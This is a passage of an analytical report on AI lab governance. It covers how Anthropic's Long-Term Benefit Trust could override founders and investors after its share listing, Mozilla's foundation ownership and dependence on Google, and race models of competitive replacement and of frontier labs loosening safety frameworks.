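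The prospectus made the Trust's main powers much clearer, but the exact terms of an override depend on the agreements. If an override needs at least a majority of the general vote, outside investors cannot use it without the founders, because everyone except the founders has a combined 49.9% of the votes.

### Replacing a director before a risky release

Suppose managers want to release a model before its tests are finished. The founders' three directors support them, and so does one of the four directors the Trust elected. If the board votes, it approves the release four to three.

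The trustees first have to learn of the plan. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Managers therefore don't need to ask them about a launch, which might not even come to a board vote. Under the rules before the listing, the Trust had a right to advance notice of actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but that right didn't obviously cover an ordinary product release.

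If the trustees find out in time, they can use the Class T share to replace the director who favours the release with one who prefers to wait, and the board then votes four to three for more testing. Investors have no vote on the replacement, and the new director would have ample legal room to choose caution.

The founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the Trust. They might also be able to object if the disputed seat is the one that needs an additional approval. Otherwise, the Trust would prevail. It could do nothing about a founder-elected director who favoured the release, but it wouldn't need to as long as its own four directors agreed.

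Vacancies could change the result. If four trustees split two against two, the director would stay in place. An empty board seat would be worse, because under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke tied board votes if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. One of the Trust's four board seats was empty at the time. If the Trust's other three directors had voted to delay a model and the remaining three directors had voted to release it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

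### The founders against the trustees

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial interests conflict with the mission. If the trustees concluded that Amodei was moving too fast, their four directors could dismiss him as chief executive, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. They could not remove him from the board, because the founders control the vote for his seat. His sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs the board.

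After that, each side could block many of the other's plans. Under Delaware law, most mergers and charter amendments need approval from both directors and shareholders. So the Trust's directors could refuse to propose an amendment that weakened the Trust, and the founders could vote down a merger those directors had negotiated.

The founders would need the employees' support to get past this. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 but prevailed over the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat and also vote. If most of them sided with Amodei, the trustees would lose both the vote and the standoff over resignations, probably faster than OpenAI's board lost.

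The staff vote could also protect the Trust. A chief executive who had lost his employees' confidence on safety could not overrule the trustees, even if all six other founders supported him. OpenAI's directors failed partly because hardly anyone at the company understood why they had acted. Trustees would have a much better chance if they could show employees the test results that alarmed them, although some of those results might be confidential.

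Anthropic's founders could also disagree among themselves. If three wanted to keep Amodei, three wanted him gone and one abstained, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote, so a 60–40 split among Class A holders would become a 60–40 split overall. Outside investors could then decide who filled the three ordinary seats, though the Trust would still have its four seats.

Anthropic is not a charity, so no state official has a duty to step in the way two attorneys general did at OpenAI. Its founders and employees would not have to persuade a regulator before overruling the Trust.

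### Investors after a collapse in the share price

Suppose Anthropic's shares fall from the offer price of $83 to $20, and investors blame the Trust for delaying a profitable model. Even if every Class A holder voted against the founders, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Their actual margin would be wider, because they own many of the Class A shares.

Amazon and Google could not make up the difference. Their Class N shares generally become Class A when they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, but the conversion only divides the same 49.9% of the vote among more shares. An activist fund could buy a large stake, publish critical letters and sue, but it could not elect a director.

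So the investors would have to win over the founders. A fall of $63 would cost each founder about $15 billion on paper. The founders have promised to give most of this money away, which may make the loss matter less to them, although people can care a great deal about how much they give to charity. The founders would also have to persuade employees whose savings had just shrunk by three-quarters. In a crash like this, founders, staff and investors might all want the same thing, and the Trust would be easiest to overrule.

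If the founders want to keep the Trust, they can now block outside investors more effectively than the old supermajority rule could, but only while they hold the Class F share. If five of the seven founders left, the share would lapse after 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, since it would still elect four directors. Class A holders would elect the other three, and the exact wording of the override would become much more important.

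### The Trust's record so far

Under Anthropic's 2023 plan, the Trust was to gain board seats as the company aged and raised money. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about charters that its author obtained from the state of Delaware, describes one milestone that depended on when the directors, rather than the trustees, determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The post gives the total raised by November 2024 as $13.7 billion.

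The Trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed whether the Trust had reached the majority promised for September 2027 and answered "Kinda". Anthropic was more than a year ahead of that outer deadline, but it had raised far more than $6 billion long before the appointment.

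The Trust's appointees lost their board majority less than seven weeks after Anthropic announced it. Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent and an earlier Trust appointee, resigned from the board in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. His resignation left three Trust appointees among six directors. The trustees had not replaced him by October 7, although they had the legal right to a majority throughout that time. During those months, the company was preparing to list its shares and rewriting its charter.

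The other two appointees were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Anthropic did not mention in its announcement who had appointed Liddell, so loops worked it out by elimination. All of the Trust's choices have run large businesses or their finances. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry where companies routinely spend years testing a product before they can sell it. Anthropic emphasized that he had overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines.

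The trustees have changed quickly too. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five. Another of those five, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board. Anthropic later announced the appointments of Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who was no longer a trustee by October 2026. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in June 2026. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, days before the prospectus appeared (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Half of the trustees had served for less than six months when Anthropic listed.

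Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which is a fair description of its members. None of the four made a career in AI alignment, although Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees should have. They can ask specialists for advice, and a former central banker has some experience of making unpopular decisions while markets watch. But if managers and worried researchers disagreed about what a test result meant, the trustees would have to rely heavily on someone else's judgment.

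There is no public case of the trustees removing a director, or of their appointees outvoting managers on a release. Nor are the trustees known to have objected when Anthropic loosened its safety framework in February 2026. This is only weak evidence that they lack influence, since quiet influence would leave few traces. Still, nobody can point to a profitable decision that Anthropic gave up because of the Trust, while OpenAI can point to two delays that its committee requested.

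### The charge that the Trust was powerless

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism posted on AI Lab Watch in 2024, argued that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that the company had not published the details. It said Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Without alleging sabotage, it argued that even a well-meant agreement could easily leave the Trust weak in practice, because it is hard to resist people with enormous sums at stake.

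Anthropic defended the override as a failsafe for an untested design. Brian Israel also told TIME in 2024 that Amazon and Google would not count towards a majority that rewrote the Trust's rules, because they had no voting shares. But Anthropic did not say what share of voting stockholders the override required. The Trust would be far weaker if two-thirds could end it than if 90% had to agree.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter, who are critics of unaccountable guardians, considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. AI Lab Watch distrusted the override because of that same investor power. Fried and Reiter still thought Anthropic's structure had not resolved the underlying tension.

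Later events resolved part of the criticism. The charter turned out to bar conversion of the Trust's share without the Trust's consent, and the listing left outside investors with too few votes to act without the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant partly to shield them from outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

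Those shareholders could have insisted on keeping the override. Perhaps they trusted the founders, or needed the listing too much to argue. They may also have thought that founders with billions of dollars in shares would use the votes much as other shareholders would. The Trust can probably now do things that outside investors dislike, but the AI Lab Watch worry remains because there is still no evidence that the Trust could do something that the founders and most of the staff dislike.

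### Suppliers who are also owners and lenders

These voting rules don't affect suppliers' contracts with Anthropic. Seven companies bought Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC's investment arm. Five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner explains that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent.

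Broadcom, which had already offered Anthropic credit towards its chip rent, bought about $1 billion of stock. Interest on the credit is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once, at 9%, and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $54 billion. Deferring the interest makes a delay easier to afford now but more expensive later, because future revenue has to cover a larger debt.

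Broadcom's interests are mostly those of a lender. A very successful launch would raise the value of its $1 billion of shares but would not increase what Anthropic owes on the notes. A disaster that bankrupted Anthropic could cost Broadcom many times more. Broadcom therefore has reason to want Anthropic to keep selling steadily and to worry about reckless sales.

Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing, but it also competes with Anthropic through Gemini. If Anthropic postponed a model for three months, Google would lose some money as a shareholder and supplier but might win customers as a rival, so it is unclear whether Google would press Anthropic to hurry. Google could still hurt Anthropic, without casting a vote or breaking an agreement, by enforcing a revenue target Anthropic had missed at a bad moment.

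AMD's investment is tied more directly to growth. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the company received and deployed AMD chips. It paid half at the listing, and the rest depends on further milestones, so Anthropic would wait longer for that money if it slowed down and installed fewer chips. The sum is small for Anthropic, but a contract like this rewards expansion no matter who elects the board.

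### Staff wealth and the next sale of shares

The listing made it easier for staff to sell their shares, but few insiders sold in the offering itself. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders were selling 23.6 million of the initial 980 million shares, so most of the employees' stock remained exposed to the market price.

One person's stake in the share price can exceed $1 billion. In *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, disclosed that on November 27 he used options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them for roughly $75 million. He still held, directly and indirectly, about 12.6 million options, worth about $1.1 billion at a share price of $90. Each $10 fall in the price would reduce their value by about $126 million. Ordinary employees have much less at stake, but they too would lose money if a delay lowered the price.

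Rao's sale reduced his exposure only slightly. Employees who sold most of their stock would have less to lose from caution when they voted their Class E shares, but the company might have to grant them more stock to keep them from leaving.

Anthropic can afford a short delay for now. Including the roughly $117 billion it expected to keep from the sale, it would have about $248 billion, and three months of contractual payments would take only about 7% of that. A board elected by the Trust could therefore order a three-month delay without the company having to raise money.

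The longer-term obligations are much larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more computing power. The company will have to pay for most of this from sales or new capital.

Anthropic can sell Class A shares without weakening the founders' majority or the Trust's hold on four seats, so investors cannot demand control in return for cash as they might at a start-up, but they can offer a lower price. To raise $100 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 1.2 billion shares at $83 each, or 2.4 billion at half that price. Existing holders, including founders and staff, would bear the extra dilution. By offering less when Anthropic is cautious, investors can make caution expensive for the people who can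 overrule the Trust.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

The prospectus states that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so shareholders' returns are not its only concern, and describes its governance structure as novel. It warns, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Other warnings mention catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Buyers could therefore have known that the board might put safety ahead of returns.

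Mowshowitz read the October prospectus closely and was less impressed. He thinks Anthropic greatly understates the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. In his reading, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own AI research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A board that accepts this plan would find it hard to delay the models that are supposed to do the research.

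Shareholders can sue over serious omissions, so companies have a legal incentive to warn of anything that might cost investors a lot of money. If Anthropic's managers expected the Trust to block a major product soon, they would have had good reason to emphasize it. Muted language suggests they expect no such clash, though lawyers often make even serious risks sound routine.

We can learn little about the Trust from buyers' willingness to accept so few votes. According to Lichtenberg, the finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. Investors had reason to tolerate founder control at a company like Anthropic, but most founders of those earlier companies wanted their shares to rise, and trustees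 who own no shares might not have that goal.

### What would settle it

Three details in the agreements matter most: how large a majority of employees must join the founders, whether employees' votes count equally, and how long the process takes. If employees voted in proportion to their shares, a few executives with large holdings could decide the outcome. A process that took several months rather than a weekend would give the trustees time to make their case and let them delay a launch even if they eventually lost.

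Outsiders will also find it easier to follow how the Trust uses its ordinary powers. A listed American company must report a director's departure within four business days, and if the director resigned over a disagreement, the company must describe it. The public will see how long the trustees leave a seat empty and whom they choose to fill it. If they leave another seat vacant for months, even a perfect trust agreement would reassure few people.

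A real dispute would be even more informative, especially if the founders wanted to release a profitable model and the trustees replaced a director to stop them. Staff would then have to choose between their chief executive and four trustees most of them may never have met.

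## What Mozilla shows about a technology firm owned by a foundation

Anthropic's trustees have to deal with founders, employees and investors who all own shares. The Mozilla Corporation, the taxable company that runs the Firefox web browser, has been wholly owned by the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation since 2005. Open-source developers led by former engineers of the browser company Netscape created the Foundation in 2003. Hershey and Novo Nordisk have outside investors alongside their controlling foundations, but Mozilla has none, and its staff hold no stock. This makes Mozilla a useful case for studying the pressures that remain without outside or employee shareholders.

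Mozilla describes its companies as having a "double bottom line" because they are supposed to serve the Foundation's vision of the internet and also make money for it. In 2023, the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from them, according to Mozilla, and $7.8 million in donations and grants. The Foundation, which is meant to guard the mission, therefore relies on the companies it supervises for much of its budget.

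### Where the money comes from

Firefox sends users' searches to a default search engine, which shows advertisements and pays Mozilla part of the revenue. The default in the United States is Google. Mozilla records these payments as royalties, which have been by far its largest source of income for years. The figures below come from the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014* and later accounts.

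| Year | Royalties | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $323 million | $267 million |
| 2021 | $528 million | $1,054 million |
| 2022 | $510 million | $1,198 million |
| 2023 | $495 million | $1,336 million |

Mozilla's total revenue was about $680 million in 2024. In 2023, royalties made up 88% of its income from royalties, subscriptions, advertising and minor sales, and its net assets equalled about 2.7 years of royalties. A company with ordinary shareholders would have come under pressure to pay some of that money out.

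The Mozilla Corporation dismissed about 250 people, roughly a quarter of its staff, in August 2020. In November 2024, TechCrunch reported that the Mozilla Foundation was laying off 30% of its employees and closing its advocacy division, although the group's net assets had grown by $138 million the year before. Advocacy is central to Mozilla's mission, but having no investors did not protect it from a budget cut.

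Firefox has lost most of its market share. Mozilla (2025) told a federal court that the browser once had 32% of the US desktop market and now has 27 million monthly users in the United States and more than 200 million worldwide. Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral* puts its global share at between 2.5% and 6%, depending on how it is measured, down from nearly 30% in 2009. Royalties rose by about half between 2014 and 2023 even as Firefox became less important, so Mozilla's income is a poor guide to how well it is serving its mission.

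### What the mission changed

Firefox blocks many of the trackers that advertisers use to follow people between websites. Mozilla argues that this forced larger companies to do the same, and quotes Apple thanking it for inspiring Apple's own anti-tracking policy. Apple did write that in 2019, but its Safari browser began limiting tracking in 2017, two years before Firefox blocked trackers by default for everyone. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and its Chrome browser still allows third-party cookies, a common tracking tool. Apple is an ordinary listed company that earns most of its money from devices, so the business model seems to explain more than the legal form. Tracking protection also cost Mozilla little directly, because a search engine can show an advertisement that matches a query without following the user between websites.

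The mission had a clearer effect on the terms of Mozilla's search deals than on its choice of partner. Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of the Foundation and former chief executive of the Corporation, testified that Mozilla would not accept an exclusive contract and insisted on letting users change the default. In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the US default. Mozilla presents the switch as a way to promote competition in search, though Yahoo had also guaranteed it a minimum revenue. Users complained, searched less and eventually began to leave Firefox. Mozilla went back to Google in 2017.

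In 2021 and 2022, Mozilla tested whether Microsoft's Bing could replace Google by switching some users' default search engine to Bing. Of those users, 35.5% changed the default again, most of them to Google. Those who stayed with Bing had accounted for a much smaller share of searches and ad clicks. Mozilla's wish to weaken Google's dominance therefore conflicted with both its income and its users' preferences.

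Advertising is the most obvious alternative source of income. Mozilla bought Anonym, a company that measures the effect of advertisements without giving advertising platforms data about individual users. Mozilla accepts that its privacy rules limit what it can earn from advertising. Subscription and advertising revenue fell from $75.7 million in 2022 to $64.8 million in 2023, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

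Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who became the Corporation's chief executive in December 2025, told The Verge that stopping ad blockers from working in Firefox could bring in another $150 million. That is about 30% of the royalties for 2023. He did not want to do it because it felt "off-mission" (*New Mozilla CEO*). Firefox still supports the browser extension system that Chrome's most powerful ad blockers relied on before Google replaced it.

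Mozilla's refusal to disable ad blockers is its best example of restraint, though the $150 million figure is the chief executive's own rough estimate. Many people use Firefox because it respects their privacy, and some would leave if it disabled their ad blockers, so an owner interested only in profit might also have refused. But such an owner would at least have been tempted to try it.

In February 2025 Mozilla published terms of use that gave it a broad licence to information people entered through Firefox, and withdrew a promise never to sell their data. Users objected angrily in public. Within days Mozilla narrowed the licence and explained that some laws define a "sale" broadly enough to cover data it shared with advertising partners. The Foundation is not known to have intervened. A mission can attract customers who will complain when a company departs from it, and in this case they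 seem to have restrained Mozilla more than its owner did.

PPC Land reported that Enzor-DeMeo also wants Firefox to become "a modern AI browser". By August 2026 Mozilla was testing Smart Window, a version of the browser with features such as AI web search and automatic tab grouping (Mendes (2026), in *Firefox Smart Window adds AI web search, automatic tab groups, and more*). Firefox lets users turn off its AI features with a single setting. The mission seems to have affected how much choice users get, but Mozilla is adding AI because of competition from other browsers.

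### Mozilla and the Google antitrust case

In 2020 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google for protecting its search monopoly, partly by paying browsers and phone makers to use its search engine by default. Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in 2024. The government then asked him to forbid the payments for ten years.

Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that such a ban would be an "existential threat". Mozilla told the court that it would lose about 85% of its US revenue and might have to leave the browser market. Mehta had already written that Firefox depended on Google's payments "for its very survival".

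In September 2025 Judge Mehta allowed Google's payments to continue. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google may not demand exclusivity or make payment conditional on keeping its search engine in place for more than a year. These rules last for six years. According to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*, Mehta thought a ban on the payments would do substantial and in some cases "crippling" harm to Google's partners, but said he was prepared to reconsider one if competition did not recover.

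The case is now before an appeals court. The states argue that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Mozilla filed another brief in August 2026, again warning that it might have to abandon Firefox (TechCentral.ie, *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’*, 2026). The Justice Department and Google have asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

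The judge agreed that the danger to Mozilla was real, and Mozilla's experience with Yahoo makes its fears plausible. Mozilla did have an obvious reason to emphasize its dependence on Google, and its reserves would give it some time to shrink or find other income. Google depends far less on Firefox, since independent browsers together supply only 2.3% of its US search traffic.

Mozilla's bargaining position depends on having a second bidder. Suppose, using made-up figures, that Firefox's searches are worth $500 million a year to Google and $300 million to Microsoft. While both can bid, Google must offer roughly $300 million or more. If a court forbids Google to pay, Microsoft can offer much less than $300 million, because Mozilla has no other bidder. Mozilla itself predicted that Microsoft would have "all the leverage" in such a negotiation.

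The case put Mozilla, a nonprofit dedicated to an open internet, in the awkward position of defending payments that had helped close part of it to competition. Mozilla officially supported neither side, but it wanted the same result as Google on the payments. *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), a statement by a Google vice president, cites Mozilla's testimony as evidence that browsers choose Google for its quality. Eugene Kimmelman, a critic of the ruling, considers the payments central to Google's monopoly.

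Mozilla may sincerely believe that this is best for the internet. Firefox runs on Gecko, the software that turns a website's code into a page on the screen. The only other major browser engines belong to Apple and Google, which would have more control over web standards if Gecko disappeared. But Mozilla would have filed much the same brief if it cared only about its income, so we can't tell from the brief which motive mattered more. There is no evidence that Google threatened to withdraw its money to influence Mozilla, which has criticized Google in public and remained free to promote other search engines. Mozilla's dependence on the payments influenced it without a threat, because it could see what losing them would mean.

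### Independence without much influence

The strongest achievement of foundation ownership is that Gecko, Mozilla's browser engine, still exists. Building an engine is expensive, and Google maintains one that other companies can use for free. Opera, then a listed Norwegian company, gave up its own engine in 2013 and sold its browser business to Chinese investors three years later. Even Microsoft, which could easily have afforded its own engine, switched to Google's. Outside shareholders would probably have pressed Mozilla to do the same, or to sell. Keeping Gecko also has some commercial value, since Mozilla's research found that some users choose Firefox because it does not run on Google's technology.

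The case against foundation ownership is that it preserved Mozilla's purpose while Firefox lost the users who gave Mozilla influence over the web. With fewer users, website developers have less reason to test their pages in Firefox, and rivals have less reason to copy its privacy features. Shareholders might have replaced the managers or demanded a new strategy years ago. The Foundation could have done the same, but it had a comfortable income and nobody was pressing it to act.

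However, Firefox's decline is weak evidence against foundation ownership. Google promoted Chrome through its search engine and put it on Android phones, while Apple and Microsoft installed their browsers on their own devices. Mozilla had no comparable way to reach people, and selling shares would not have given it an operating system. The evidence that foundation ownership helps preserve independence is stronger, because companies with other owners faced a similar decision about whether to keep their own browser engines and gave them up.

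### What carries over to AI labs

Much of Mozilla's experience does not apply to frontier labs, first because they need far more money. Mozilla invested $30 million in research on trustworthy AI through its subsidiary Mozilla.ai, while Anthropic's listing and private sale raised about 4,000 times as much. Mozilla's net assets at the end of 2023 would cover Anthropic's computing commitments for about a week. A foundation that kept full ownership of a frontier lab could not have paid for the lab's growth from retained surpluses.

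Mozilla's employees also have no shares that would lose value if the company postponed a product. They can leave for better-paid jobs, but they have never had a stake like the one OpenAI's staff were about to cash in when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Speed matters less too, because a browser that gets a new feature three months late will not usually fall a generation behind. A carelessly built browser can expose people's private information, but nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe. The Mozilla Foundation has therefore never had to decide whether to stop a product that might do enormous harm and was also worth billions.

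Mozilla's dependence on Google does carry over to AI labs. A company without investors still needs money, and a customer that provides most of it can pressure the company as investors would. A lab with no outside shareholders would still need its compute partners' chips, so its guardians could resist pressure more easily if the lab had several suppliers and customers and enough cash to survive losing one.

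The appeal could provide a much better test. If the court bans Google's payments, Mozilla will have to decide whether to spend its reserves, cut its work on Gecko or accept the kinds of advertising it has refused. Keeping its privacy rules while its income collapsed would be stronger evidence for foundation ownership than anything it did while Google was paying. Records of disputes between the Foundation and the Corporation would also help, especially any case in which the Foundation stopped managers from taking a profitable deal.

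Comparing Mozilla with other companies could help separate the effect of foundation ownership from the effect of relying on one source of income. Thunderbird, an email program with over 20 million daily users, belongs to the same Foundation but gets much of its funding from users' donations, according to Mozilla. The Swiss email company Proton has a foundation as its main shareholder and earns its money from subscriptions. If such companies more readily turn down money that conflicts with their missions, Mozilla's compromises probably owe more to Google's payments than to foundation ownership. Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, listed its shares in 2024 with a charity as its largest shareholder. It is closer to the labs in one respect, because the charity shares ownership with outside investors.

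## Whether one lab's restraint matters if rivals fill the gap

If a frontier lab's board holds back a dangerous model, rivals may sell something similar to the same customers, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Because of this competitive replacement, a corporate structure could restrain a lab enough to make it give up a large profit without making the public any safer.

### When replacement cancels restraint

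A simple formula shows when replacement cancels the benefit. Suppose a lab gives up x units of some activity, each of which would do harm h. Rivals take up a fraction r of those units and do harm k with each one. Total harm changes by

rkx − hx,

so it falls only if

r < h / k.

In an invented example, each unit of the lab's activity does 1 unit of harm (h) and each unit of its rivals' activity does 2 (k). Restraint then breaks even when rivals take up half of what the lab gives up. If the lab gives up 100 units and rivals take up 30, harm falls from 100 to 60. If rivals take up 80, it rises to 160. But if rivals are as careful as the lab, they can't make the total worse even by taking up everything. Anyone who thinks restraint does net harm must therefore believe both that rivals replace much of the activity and that they are less careful.

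Only what rivals do because the lab held back counts towards r. If a rival was going to release its own model anyway, the release doesn't count, but any extra customers it gains because of the lab's restraint do. Labs also argue that an additional dangerous model adds little risk when rivals already have their own. This is a separate claim, that h is small, and it could be true even if r were zero.

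Replacement also takes time. Suppose the lab would have carried on the activity for T months, and rivals need d months before they can start. Total harm then falls if

r < (h / k) × T / (T − d).

With h at 1, k at 2 and a year of activity, a three-month lag raises the break-even point from 0.5 to about 0.67. A six-month lag raises it to 1, so rivals would have to take up all of the lab's forgone activity to cancel the benefit. If a lab only postpones a launch by three months, a rival that needs longer than that to catch up replaces none of the forgone activity.

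This arithmetic works for harms that grow with use, such as fraud, but not for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If a rival would cause the catastrophe six months later, the lab's restraint only delays it, and the delay is valuable only if someone uses that time to make the catastrophe less likely.

### How fast rivals catch up

Leads at the frontier have been short. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought Anthropic was arguably ahead when he published *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in April 2026. He later wrote that it had fallen behind by the third quarter. One commentator's impressions are a rough measure, but OpenAI's quick succession of releases that summer also suggests that leads were changing quickly.

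Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. In 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. They probably have a high k, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the model.

A reasonable guess is that rivals need three to six months to match a lab that is clearly ahead. If that lab gave up a year of some activity, the break-even point in the example above would be between 0.67 and 1, so its restraint would probably do some good. A lab whose rival has a comparable model nearly ready gets almost none of this benefit. Customers can also switch to a rival's existing products within days. None of these figures measures r, which depends on how many customers switch and what they then do.

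### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study why AI developers might cut corners on safety. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

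A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' hostility to each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when these effects balance, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives

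s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. More teams and more hostility therefore both lower safety.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the paper's formulas when μ is 2. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
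|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. Frontier labs publish test scores and sell their models openly, so they are nearer to this case. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that teams need for an agreement.

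Adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The race model explains why labs might cut corners, but in it one lab's caution can still lower the chance of disaster. If two fully hostile teams don't know their own or each other's capability, and μ is 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team switches to complete safety while the other changes nothing, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, but the chance of disaster also falls, to about 44%. The other team's best response is then to raise its own safety level to about 0.82, because it can now win without cutting so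 many corners. That reduces the chance of disaster to about 12%.

This happens because both teams in the race model have the same goals and differ only in luck. People who worry about replacement think some rivals care less about safety, a difference the model leaves out.

The model also assumes that the race has one winner, while real labs sell competing AI models side by side and keep releasing new ones. It treats safety only as something that slows a team down, although customers may pay more for an AI model that reliably does what they ask. The teams choose once, with no regulator and no reputation to protect. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could include uncertain knowledge, unequal hostility between teams and a gradual race. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing situations within the model, but they are not forecasts.

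### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the race model, keeping this promise would remove a team and reduce hostility. The promise also fits the replacement formula, because handing work to a rival that is at least as careful can't increase the harm. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and its leaders would have to admit that a competitor was ahead and trustworthy.

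In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, its published policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

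These conditions would prevent OpenAI from copying the least careful lab. They would work less well if two labs each treated the other's latest release as a reason to relax their safeguards a little. Each step could look harmless, and Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reaching a dangerous equilibrium in this way. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make the decisions and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The committee could therefore ask whether an adjustment was necessary, but it would need good information about both the rival's model and OpenAI's own. As of June 2026, OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

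### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy.

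Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 text allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. The exception was broader in the second version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

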